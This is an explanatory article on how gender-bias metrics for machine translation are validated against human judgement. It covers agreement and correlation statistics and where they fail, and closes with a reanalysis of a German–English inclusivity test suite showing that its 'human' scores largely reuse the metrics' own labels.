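# Validating gender-bias metrics for machine translation against human annotation: what correlation coefficients show and where they fail

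## What do gender-bias metrics in machine translation measure, and why check them against people?

Many languages mark the gender of the people a sentence mentions, and machine translation systems have long made mistakes with that gender, mostly by using a masculine form where the text calls for a feminine one or for neither. A gender-bias metric is an automatic procedure for scoring this behaviour. Researchers run a system on a test suite (a set of source sentences built to test one phenomenon, here gender) and apply the metric to the translations. Because the metric's scores can be wrong, researchers validate it by asking people to label or rate some of the same translations and comparing those judgments with the metric's output.

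### Why a translation has to pick a gender

The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. In Italian, a woman says "sono contenta" and a man says "sono contento", so a translator who wants the ordinary adjective has to choose between them. *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), uses this pair to illustrate the problem. It arises because Italian has grammatical gender. Nouns are masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and many participles change their endings to agree with the noun or person they describe.

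A translation may have to mark the speaker's gender on several words in a sentence. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", which becomes "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" for a woman and "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai" for a man. The French version marks gender only on "born" (*née* or *né*), since *j'ai grandi* ("I grew up") is the same for everybody. Italian also has adjectives that don't change with gender, such as *triste* ("sad"). A metric therefore has to find the few words that do mark gender.

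Whether the choice is right depends on the source, and here three cases come apart.

Sometimes the source text shows a person's gender. In "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", the pronoun "he" shows that the Commissioner is a man, so the Italian translation should use the masculine *il Commissario*. The sentence comes from mGeNTE, a test suite that Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues built from European Parliament proceedings (*Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, 2025).

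Some source sentences, such as "I am happy", don't state the speaker's gender, but that gender may still determine the right translation. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, labelled speakers in recorded TED talks by the pronouns in their public TED profiles. A system that receives only the written sentence has to guess, and its guesses are mostly masculine. When Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, gave two language models ambiguous sentences with no instruction about gender, masculine forms outnumbered feminine ones by about nine to one. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) still found a masculine default in translations from English into four languages, with exceptions, particularly in Dutch.

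Some sentences refer to a group whose gender is mixed or unknown, such as "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law." The original Italian translation uses the masculine plural *i pensionati*, while the neutral version in mGeNTE uses *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"), which leaves the pensioners' gender open. Gender-inclusive translation, which many studies call gender-neutral, avoids assigning a gender that the source does not give.

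Whoever builds the test suite decides where to draw the line between gender that is "unstated" and gender that is "beside the point". The masculine *i pensionati* ("the pensioners") was acceptable in the parliamentary record but is an error in mGeNTE. Metrics can't correct this decision, which is made before anything is counted.

### Matching annotated words

The most direct metric checks for particular words. Bentivogli and colleagues built a test suite called MuST-SHE from TED talks. Annotators marked every gendered word in a human reference translation and paired it with its opposite-gender form, such as *nata* with *nato* or *cresciuta* with *cresciuto*. A program then searches the system's output for either word in each pair.

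Gaido and colleagues turned this into two scores. Let N be the number of annotated words in the test suite, C the number that the system produces in the correct form, and W the number that it produces in the gender-swapped form. Then:

Coverage = (C + W) / N

Gender accuracy = C / (C + W)

Coverage is the share of annotated words that the metric can measure. Gender accuracy is the share of those words that have the correct gender. The two are separated because C / N alone doesn't distinguish between writing a different word altogether and writing the expected word with the wrong ending.

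Gaido and colleagues tested a text translation system from English into Italian on sentences where only the speaker's gender decides the correct form. Its coverage was 63.83% and its gender accuracy 51.45%, so out of every 100 annotated words, about 33 came out in the right gender, 31 in the wrong gender and 36 not at all. Accuracy was 88.49% on masculine words and 16.23% on feminine ones, a pattern that comes from writing the masculine nearly every time rather than choosing a gender at random.

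Word matching typically fails on synonyms. For "I was elected", spoken by a woman, the reference has *eletta*. Two of the systems in the same study wrote "Fui selezionata" ("I was selected"), which is correctly feminine but contains neither *eletta* nor *eletto*, so it counts as out of coverage and is excluded from the accuracy score. When Gaido and colleagues read a sample of such cases, about two thirds were fluent translations that kept the meaning, either through a synonym or through a phrasing that needed no gender marking. The rest were plain mistakes, such as the French "Quand j'ai été tuée" ("when I was killed") for "When I was a kid". A reader can immediately tell these mistakes from the valid translations, but word matching leaves both unscored.

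How much this matters depends on whether the unscored translations resemble the scored ones, and the evidence conflicts. Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge all outputs on one test suite. It rated ChatGPT 3.5 as 94.7% accurate on the scored sentences and 79.9% on the rest, and Llama 2 as 82.6% and 64.8%, which suggests that word matching overstates a system's accuracy. But in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025), a manual reading of the unscored English-to-Italian outputs left the accuracy scores largely unchanged. Human reading is a better method than a language model's judgment, though the two studies also used different systems and sentences, so neither result establishes what would happen on a new test suite.

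The synonym problem is worse for inclusive language in English, because most English nouns carry no gender. If the annotated pair is "anchor" and "anchorman", a system that writes "presenter" avoids the masculine form but gets no credit. *Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a second score, the Inclusivity Index.

One variant of word matching scores every sentence. In *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) count a translation as incorrect if it contains any word that appears in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one, and as correct otherwise. For a sentence about a male librarian translated into Spanish, the forbidden words would include *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada* ("run over", feminine). Synonyms still cause errors, but in the opposite direction, because a feminine synonym for the librarian is not on the forbidden list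 and a translation with the wrong gender can therefore count as correct.

### Aligning words and reading their endings

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) measured gender bias without annotated reference translations, which are expensive. Their test suite, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Here "her" refers to the doctor, so a good Spanish translation uses the feminine *la doctora*.

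First, a system translates all the sentences. An alignment program then uses statistics over the whole set to match English words to their translations, such as "the doctor" to *el doctor*. Finally, a morphological analyser (software that reads grammatical features from the form of a word) determines the gender of the matched word, and the metric compares it with the gender in the English sentence.

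The test produces three scores: the percentage of people whose gender is translated correctly, the performance gap between male and female roles, and the gap between stereotypical roles (a female nurse) and anti-stereotypical ones (a male receptionist). In 2019, Google Translate got 53.1% of genders right when translating from English into Spanish, with gaps of 23.4 and 21.3 points. Adding "pretty" before the female characters and "handsome" before the male ones raised accuracy to 63.5%. The pronoun already indicates the character's gender, so the gain suggests that the system relied on stereotyped associations and often failed to use the pronoun.

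Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check a sample because the metric can record the wrong gender for two reasons. First, the program may match words incorrectly. Suppose the source describes a female doctor, and the translation has *el doctor* (masculine) and *la enfermera* ("the nurse", feminine). If the program links "doctor" to *la enfermera*, the metric records a correctly feminine doctor, even though the translation made the doctor male. Second, a word's form may not show its gender. Italian and French shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel for both genders, and Hebrew spells the masculine and feminine of "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks. Stanovsky and colleagues also describe Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") as having no feminine inflection, so a system may have had no feminine form to choose.

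Researchers still infer gender from grammar in this way. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) covers translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French, and infers the gender of each occupation from the article before it. This rule fails when the French article is shortened to *l'*, which is used for both genders. A Basque sentence about a doctor needn't specify a gender, so no single translation can be marked wrong for the gender it uses. The paper instead compares the overall mix of masculine and feminine occupations with labour statistics for the Basque Country.

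### Asking a classifier or a language model for a label

Neither approach works well when the desired translation is neutral, because a sentence has too many good neutral versions for any list of expected words to cover. For mGeNTE, three professional translators per language wrote neutral versions of the same sentences. They produced identical wording in 11% of cases in Spanish, 9.3% in German and 14.9% in Greek. Because neutral wording varies so much, *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (Piergentili, 2023), which introduced mGeNTE's English–Italian predecessor, proposed a metric that needs no reference translation.

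Such a metric labels the output. One version is a classifier, a model trained on examples to sort sentences into "gendered" and "neutral". Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, object that existing classifiers ignore the source text. They instead use a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Across five models, accuracy improved when the model annotated individual phrases before labelling the whole sentence. Lee and colleagues use a similar judge for masculine and feminine forms. It receives the source, the translation, a person mentioned in the text and the gender that person should have, and returns "accurate" or "inaccurate".

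This gets around the synonym problem, since a language model can handle *selezionata* as easily as *eletta*. But the label may be wrong, and the metric doesn't show when it is. Lee and colleagues tested their judge on human translations whose gender they already knew. On one French set its precision was 81.4%, meaning that nearly a fifth of the translations it accepted had the wrong gender. On a sample of 200 English–Spanish machine translations, half of them out of coverage, it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

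A correct label can still describe a translation poorly. Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* that a system which translates "I am happy" as "Sono triste" ("I am sad") succeeds by this measure because *triste* does not mark gender. A translation can also mention several people and use neutral wording for only some of them. Three annotators in that study put about 15% of GPT-4's attempts at neutral Italian into this partly neutral group. A two-way classifier must label each of these translations either "gendered" or "neutral".

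### Comparing translation quality between genders

The last approach looks for a gap between general quality scores, usually BLEU scores. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. It gives one number for a whole set of translations, normally from 0 to 100.

Currey and colleagues wrote each English test sentence in two versions, one about a woman and one about a man, and had each version translated by professionals. Their gender quality gap is:

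Gender quality gap = BLEU (masculine set) − BLEU (feminine set)

A positive gap means that output about men is closer to the human references than output about women. The gap is meant to detect whether a system translates sentences about women less well in general, which gender accuracy misses when every gendered ending is correct.

Bentivogli and colleagues had earlier used BLEU differently, scoring the same output against the correct reference and a gender-swapped one and taking the difference. For one English–Italian system, the difference was 0.8 points on feminine forms and 2.7 on masculine ones. Among the gendered words alone, the same system produced the correct form 33.7% of the time and the wrong one 24.5% of the time for feminine forms, compared with 47.6% and 11.2% for masculine forms. The BLEU differences are much smaller because only about 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 words in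 the test suite carry the relevant gender marking.

BLEU also depends on the other 28,000 words, so differences unrelated to gender can affect the gap between the feminine and masculine scores. One of Currey and colleagues' sentence pairs has "dour nuns" in the feminine version and "dour monks" in the masculine, and the French references have *religieuses* and *moines*. A system that writes *nonnes*, another French word for nuns, loses points on the feminine version even though the gender is correct. The gap alone cannot show whether such differences cancel out over hundreds of sentences. A higher BLEU score also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate gender. In Gaido and colleagues' comparison, the system with the highest BLEU score into Italian, 33.59, had the lowest gender accuracy, while a speech system with a BLEU score of 27.79 reached 87.02% gender accuracy.

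### Why the metric needs a human standard

Anyone who reads both languages can easily spot these mistakes, so people could in principle do all the scoring. They did so in the 2024 study of GPT-4, which covered 200 translations per system and prompt. But the mGeNTE researchers wanted a label for each of nearly 120,000 translations, produced by five models using four prompt designs on four language pairs, with about 1,500 sentences per pair.

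Savoldi and colleagues used a language model as the judge, after checking it against human labels. Piergentili and colleagues had tested the method only on text written by humans, and it might not have worked as well on clumsier machine output. Savoldi and colleagues therefore annotated 1,000 machine translations by hand and compared several candidate judges with those labels. The best one, GPT-4o, matched the human label 92% of the time. Its macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight however rare one of them is, was lower, at 0.87. Nobody read most of the remaining translations. The reason to trust their labels is that the judge agreed with people on the 1,000 annotated translations, and such agreement is the best evidence available for a metric that replaces a human reader.

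## How are metric scores compared with human judgements?

Agreement is how often two sources give the same item the same label or value. Savoldi and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o matched the human label for 92% of translations. Many metrics produce a score instead of a label, and researchers usually check those by correlation, which is how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation doesn't show how accurate a metric is, since a metric can correlate perfectly with human scores and still get every score wrong.

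### Agreement between labels

Suppose people label 90 of 100 translations gendered and 10 neutral. A classifier labels 8 of the 10 neutral translations correctly but calls 6 of the gendered ones neutral. Its raw agreement with people is 92% (8 + 84 of 100), only slightly higher than the 90% a program would get by labelling every translation gendered.

Precision and recall look at one label at a time. For "neutral" they are:

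Precision = correct "neutral" labels / all "neutral" labels from the classifier = 8/14 ≈ 57%

Recall = correct "neutral" labels / all translations that people call neutral = 8/10 = 80%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.67

F1 for the label "neutral" leaves out the 84 gendered translations that the classifier labelled correctly, so the larger class can't inflate it. For the label "gendered", the same classifier has an F1 of 0.95, and macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.81. F1 alone doesn't show whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts a label. Here recall is higher than precision because the classifier overcounts neutral translations, labelling 14 as neutral where people found 10.

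Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. In the example, pₑ = 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.788, so κ ≈ 0.62. The program that always outputs "gendered" has κ = 0.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

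Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same translation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For the classifier, α is also about 0.62. α is useful because it works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, and because researchers can decide how much each disagreement counts. On a numerical scale they typically square the difference, so a disagreement between scores of 40 and 80 counts far more than one between 40 and 42. Raw agreement and ordinary kappa count both disagreements equally.

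None of these statistics has a fixed pass mark. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a metric's agreement with people against the agreement between annotators. On chemistry texts, a subject new to the metrics, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for the human annotators.

### Correlation between scores

Let hᵢ be the human score of item i and mᵢ the metric's score, with h̄ and m̄ for the averages. Pearson's r is:

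r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

Each product in the numerator is positive when the two scores are both above their averages or both below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. So r does not depend on the level or scale of the scores, and it understates the strength of a relationship that is perfectly regular but curved.

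Pearson's r is also very sensitive to outliers. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated results from the yearly comparison of metrics run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had an r of 0.92 with human ratings. Without two unusually weak systems, r was −0.01. YiSi-2's scores separated those two systems from the rest, but had almost no linear relationship with human ratings of the other 20.

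Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. If no scores are tied, and dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks among n items, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Ranks limit the effect of outliers but discard the size of the gaps between scores. If a metric ranks five systems correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9 whether people scored those two systems 60 and 70 or 60 and 60.1. According to Mathur and colleagues, WMT first used ρ but replaced it with r in 2014 because so many pairs of systems were nearly tied.

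Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair of items is concordant if people and the metric put them in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's τ contain the same information, since τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. For example, a single swapped pair among five systems gives an accuracy of 0.9 and a τ of 0.8. Values of τ and ρ for the same data aren't interchangeable either. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.711 and a τ of 0.422 for COMET, a learned quality metric, on Esperanto–Spanish translations. Accuracy is easier to interpret and better suited to developers, who usually want to know whether the new system is better than the old one. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann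 and colleagues, 2021) made that argument with 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems.

Pairwise accuracy still gives a near-tie the same weight as a large difference between systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted for 2024 according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026), instead compares the statistical confidence of the human and metric rankings. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores produces a p-value for one system being better, and the same test on the metric's scores produces another. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, and the final score is the average over all pairs. A metric therefore loses little for misordering two systems that the human scores barely separate.

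Ties are a bigger problem for gender than for general quality, because gender labels take only two or three values. If people split 100 translations evenly between "gendered" and "neutral", 2,450 of the 4,950 possible pairs are tied. The usual version of tau for tied data is:

τ_b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m) )

T_h counts pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m counts pairs tied only in the metric's. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both, so a metric gets no credit for correctly scoring two translations as equal. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, illustrate this with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six wrong, because it gives different scores to the four equal translations. Their τ_b values are 0.78 and 0.77.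 Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a correct pair, which gives accuracies of 0.93 and 0.60.

### Perfect correlation, wrong scores

Suppose people judge what percentage of each system's output is inclusive, for five systems, and three metrics try to estimate the same percentages.

| | Scores for the five systems | r | ρ and τ | Mean error | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
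| People | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | | | | |
| Metric A | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 1 | 1 | 10 points | 0.55 |
| Metric B | 42, 49, 63, 68, 79 | 0.992 | 1 | 1.8 points | 0.99 |
| Metric C | 10, 11, 12, 13, 80 | 0.73 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.08 |

Metric A has the highest r, and yet it is a much worse measuring instrument than B. It overrates the weakest system by 20 points and halves every gap: the best system is twice as inclusive as the worst according to people, and only a third more inclusive according to A. B is never more than 3 points off. It loses a little correlation because its small errors don't fall on a line, whereas A's large errors do. (Alpha, calculated here with squared differences, puts the two metrics in the right order because it compares the values themselves.)

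Shifting metric scores or rescaling them by a positive factor doesn't change r. If every metric score m is replaced with a + bm, where b is positive, the mean becomes a + bm̄. Each deviation mᵢ − m̄ then becomes b(mᵢ − m̄), because a drops out. The factor b appears once in the numerator of r and once in the denominator, so it cancels. Metric A is 40 plus half the human score, so its r with the human scores is 1.

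Rank coefficients are unaffected by even more changes, because ρ, τ and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order of the scores. Metric C therefore gets a perfect rank correlation even though its scores for four of the five systems are off by 30 points or more. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) illustrates this with a relationship that always rises but isn't linear, for which ρ and τ are 1 and r is lower.

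Subtracting 40 from metric A's scores and doubling the result reproduces the human scores exactly, which no such formula can do for B. This is a good reason to care about r if somebody is going to recalibrate the metric, but A's scores are still wrong if they are published without the correction. The formula also has to come from human scores on the same scale, and it has to keep working on systems that nobody has annotated.

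So a correlation coefficient can't support a claim such as "60% of outputs are inclusive". Metric A has an r of 1 even though it gives 60 for a system whose true figure is 40. The published coefficients for inclusivity metrics have the same limitation. To defend the 60%, researchers would have to report how far above or below the human percentages the metric's percentages are.

### System level and sentence level

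Take N systems that each translate the same M source sentences. This produces N × M translations, each with a human score and a metric score. At system level, researchers average each system's scores first and then correlate the N pairs of averages. At sentence level they keep the individual scores, and can group them in three ways:

- all N × M translations together
- separately for each source sentence, comparing the N systems' versions of it, and then averaging the M coefficients
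- separately for each system, comparing its M translations, and then averaging the N coefficients

The names for these groupings are inconsistent across papers. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), "item level" means a coefficient for each system, while in Deutsch and colleagues' paper, "group-by-item" means a coefficient for each source sentence.

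Correlation coefficients are usually much higher at system level than within a single system's output. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate texts from 0 to 100 in several tasks, including translation and summarization. On average, the correlation between its ratings and human judgements was about 0.92 at system level and 0.35 within a system's output.

Averaging explains most of that kind of gap between sentence-level and system-level correlations. Suppose a metric's score for each translation is the human score plus a random error. If the human scores within one system have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the sentence-level correlation is only 1/√(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32. Averaging over 1,000 sentences shrinks the error in each system's score to 3/√1000 ≈ 0.095. If the systems' human averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the system-level correlation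 is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.095²) ≈ 0.95. The metric is the same in both cases, so a correlation of 0.95 at system level doesn't show that a metric is better than one with 0.5 at sentence level. Averaging only removes random errors. If a metric always underrates one system, perhaps because that system often uses synonyms missing from the metric's word list, averaging over more sentences won't correct the bias.

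The ranking of metrics can also change with the level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at system level, but older metrics that use a reference translation beat them at sentence level. Someone choosing between two systems needs the system-level result, while someone flagging individual translations for correction needs the sentence-level one.

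System-level coefficients also depend on which systems are compared. In WMT's human evaluations, meaning errors varied more between systems than fluency errors did (average variance 0.36 versus 0.12). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours metrics that are sensitive to meaning. The choice of systems could easily affect correlations for gender metrics too. If all the systems in a study have nearly the same gender accuracy, even a good metric may show a low correlation, because there is little difference to detect.

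How translations are grouped can affect a correlation as much as the level at which it is calculated. De Gibert and de Gibert had one annotator per translation direction pick the best and worst of three translations for each of 100 sentences. For COMET on Esperanto–Spanish, τ averaged 0.422 when they calculated it separately for each sentence, but its absolute value was only 0.177 when they pooled all the translations.

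Pooling can also reward a metric for something irrelevant. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 metrics on English–German translations, including a decoy that uses only the source sentence and therefore gives every translation of it the same score. When translations were grouped by source sentence, the decoy scored 0, as it should. When all translations were pooled, it reached an r of 0.262 and came 13th, ahead of BLEU at 0.149, presumably because some sentences are harder to translate and the decoy can predict this from the source text.

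Gender test suites are especially prone to this problem because a system can be far more accurate on masculine words than on feminine ones. A "metric" that predicted "correct" for every masculine word and "wrong" for every feminine one, without using the translation at all, could still correlate strongly with the truth. On a test set split evenly between the two, with the accuracies of Gaido and colleagues' English–Italian system (about 88% and 16%), its r would be about 0.72.

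Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that r over pooled translations gave the most stable ranking of metrics. They repeatedly split their data in half and ranked 32 metrics on each half. The two rankings had an average τ of 0.774 with pooled r, compared with 0.698 with system-level r. This is weak evidence for pooling, since differences in sentence difficulty would raise a decoy's r in both halves. DiIanni and Deutsch instead calculate r on the pooled differences between translations of the same sentence, which gives the source-only decoy a score of 0.

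Grouping by sentence can leave some correlations undefined. If every system gets a sentence right, the human labels for it are all the same, and the denominators of r, ρ and τ_b are zero. The same thing happens when the metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Researchers generally drop such sentences from the average, so a metric that produces many ties is tested on fewer sentences. In Deutsch and colleagues' data, MaTESe had a higher τ_b than Metric-X, 0.281 against 0.270, but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had a τ_b of 0.296.

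### When the correlation is the bias score

Some studies of gender bias report a correlation as a result for a translation system, not as validation of a metric. The benchmark in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* compares translations from Basque with labour statistics. For each occupation, it takes the percentage of feminine forms in a system's translations and the percentage of women who do the job in the Basque Country. The system's result is Pearson's r between the two across occupations. For translation into Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest r, 0.487, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 0.066.

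The 0.487 coefficient means that GPT-5's choice of gender moderately follows the local job market. It doesn't measure the benchmark's agreement with human annotators, because none of these coefficients use human judgments of translations. It also doesn't show whether a translation should follow the job market.

Because the score is a correlation coefficient (r), it also can't detect a general excess of masculine forms. A system could halve the share of feminine forms for every occupation and keep the same score. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* therefore adds a second measure, GRAPE, which divides a system's share of masculine (or feminine) forms by the share in the labour statistics and subtracts 1. A value of 0 means the shares match, and 1 means the form appears twice as often as expected. For housekeepers, 3.5% of whom are men, the masculine score into Spanish was 23.4, which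 works out to masculine forms in about 85% of translations.

The paper's validation step measures agreement. The researchers used a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to extract the occupations from the translations, then checked its output by hand on 100 random sentences. The output was correct 95.5% of the time.

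## What did a comparison of two inclusivity metrics with human judgement find?

Inclusivity Accuracy and the Inclusivity Index both label a translation by searching it for two annotated words. When neither word appears, Inclusivity Accuracy drops the translation, while the Index assumes it is inclusive. Savoldi and colleagues compared both metrics with human judgement in *Test Suites Task* and concluded that the Index is more reliable because its scores correlated more closely with the human ones. There is a good case for the Index in their data, but the correlation isn't part of it, because the human score reuses the metrics' own labels for most of the translations and excludes the kind of translation on which the Index does worst.

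### The test suite

The suite, INES ("Inclusive Evaluation Suite"), has 162 German sentences for translation into English. One is "Der Polizist half der alten Dame, die Straße sicher zu überqueren", about somebody helping an old lady across the street. A system can translate *der Polizist* as "police officer", which INES counts as inclusive, or "policeman", which it counts as non-inclusive. There are 48 such pairs of English terms. More than half are job titles, such as "firefighter"/"fireman", and the others include "human-made"/"man-made", "husband and wife"/"man and wife", and a few pronouns.

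The inclusive term is always the desired one, whichever form the German source uses. The source uses a masculine generic (a masculine form meant to cover everybody) in 141 of the sentences and an inclusive term in only 21. A system therefore usually has to be more inclusive than its source to score well.

GPT-3.5 drafted the suite, writing six German sentences for each pair of terms. A linguist then corrected the 288 sentences and cut them to 162. Savoldi and colleagues warn that using a related model to draft the test may have helped GPT-4, the highest scorer. FBK, the Italian research institute where they work, distributes the suite under an open licence.

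The translations came from 13 systems in WMT's 2023 comparison: GPT-4 with five example translations in its prompt, six anonymized online services, two deliberately weakened versions of the open model NLLB, and four systems from participating teams. Each system translated 162 sentences, for a total of 2,106 translations.

### Two assumptions about unmatched translations

Let N be the number of sentences, i the number of translations that contain the annotated inclusive term, and n the number that contain the annotated non-inclusive term. Then:

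Inclusivity Accuracy = i / (i + n)

Inclusivity Index = 1 − n / N

Suppose that out of 100 translations, 30 contain the inclusive term, 30 contain the non-inclusive one and 40 contain neither. Accuracy is 50%, based only on the 60 matched translations. That figure holds for the whole system only if the 40 out-of-coverage translations also split evenly. The Index is 70% because it counts all 40 as inclusive.

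For masculine and feminine forms, Accuracy's assumption had held up well. In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (2022), the same research group had linguists read more than 5,000 out-of-coverage words in translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. The manual results followed the same pattern as the automatic accuracy scores. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* reports a later check in Italian, where adding the hand-labelled words changed accuracy by 0.23 to 2.89 percentage points, depending on the system and the speaker's gender. This makes sense because a synonym of a gendered Italian adjective is usually gendered too.

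Savoldi and colleagues expected English to be different, since most of its nouns carry no gender. If most out-of-coverage translations are inclusive synonyms, such as "entrepreneur" where INES lists "business person", Accuracy leaves out a system's good translations but still counts its bad ones, so it scores the system too low. They proposed the Index for this reason, before looking at any correlation.

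### Scores and coefficients

To get a human score, the researchers read every out-of-coverage translation and labelled the relevant term as inclusive, non-inclusive, or a translation error that made inclusivity impossible to judge. Each system's score is its percentage of inclusive terms, excluding the errors. All figures here are percentages, in order of the human score.

| System | Coverage | Accuracy | Index | Human score |
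|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-5shot | 64.81 | 65.71 | 77.78 | 76.73 |
| ONLINE-W | 75.31 | 48.36 | 61.11 | 60.25 |
| AIRC | 53.70 | 37.93 | 66.67 | 59.03 |
| ONLINE-Y | 74.07 | 45.83 | 59.88 | 58.13 |
| ZenhHuiMT | 73.46 | 44.54 | 59.26 | 56.60 |
| ONLINE-B | 70.99 | 41.74 | 58.64 | 56.25 |
| ONLINE-A | 74.69 | 42.98 | 57.41 | 55.28 |
| ONLINE-M | 70.37 | 36.84 | 55.56 | 52.53 |
| Lan-BridgeMT | 68.52 | 36.94 | 56.79 | 52.26 |
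| ONLINE-G | 74.07 | 35.00 | 51.85 | 48.45 |
| GTCOM_Peter | 74.69 | 33.06 | 50.00 | 48.13 |
| NLLB_MBR_BLEU | 73.46 | 29.41 | 48.15 | 46.25 |
| NLLB_Greedy | 74.07 | 31.67 | 49.38 | 44.03 |

(The published ranking lists NLLB_MBR_BLEU above GTCOM_Peter, but the published coefficients fit the order of the scores, as given here.)

The correlations are at system level, so each coefficient compares 13 pairs of numbers:

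| Metric | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity Accuracy | 0.9601 | 0.8205 | 0.9285 |
| Inclusivity Index | 0.9738 | 0.9231 | 0.9835 |

Savoldi and colleagues call both correlations satisfactory. Because the Index does better on all three, they conclude that it is "a more reliable indicator of inclusivity" and the metric best suited to inclusive translation into English.

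The values of τ are easy to trace back to the table. Thirteen systems make 78 pairs. The Index puts three of them in the wrong order: AIRC and ONLINE-W, Lan-BridgeMT and ONLINE-M, and the two NLLB systems. Accuracy gets seven pairs wrong, and four of those involve AIRC, which people rank third and Accuracy ranks seventh. (With so few systems, it is a separate question whether the differences between the coefficients are statistically meaningful.)

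In the table, Accuracy is below the human score for every system, by 14 points on average, and the Index is above it for every system, by 3 points on average. The Index therefore estimates the share of a system's output that is inclusive much more accurately. But the two values of r, 0.96 and 0.97, are nearly the same, because a constant error doesn't affect r.

### What the human score contains

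People read only the out-of-coverage translations, which the word-matching program could not label. For the rest, the human score uses the program's label, which is non-inclusive for a translation with "policeman" and inclusive for one with "police officer". The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. By this reconstruction, the program labelled 1,494 of the 2,106 translations and people labelled 612, so about 71% of the "human" judgements are automatic.

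Let m be the number of non-inclusive translations that people found among the out-of-coverage ones, and e the number of translation errors. The researchers exclude the errors, which leaves N − e translations, of which n + m are non-inclusive. So:

Human score = 1 − (n + m) / (N − e)

Inclusivity Index = 1 − n / N

If m and e are both zero, the two formulas are identical and the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the systems wrote. Both numbers are small for most systems. For example, ONLINE-W has n = 63, m = 1 and e = 1, so its human score is 1 − 64/161 = 60.25% and its Index is 1 − 63/162 = 61.11%. The Index is never below the human score because m and e lower only the human score. A larger m adds non-inclusive translations to the human count, and a larger e shrinks the total by which that count is divided.

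Accuracy also overlaps with the human score, since both use i and n. The overlap is so large that an r above 0.9 in this design needn't reflect any human judgement. If the annotators had ignored the text and called exactly half of each system's out-of-coverage translations inclusive, the reconstructed counts would give a "human" score with an r of about 0.93 with the Index and 0.99 with Accuracy. The real labels did affect which metric came out ahead, because Accuracy would have had the higher correlation under the arbitrary ones.

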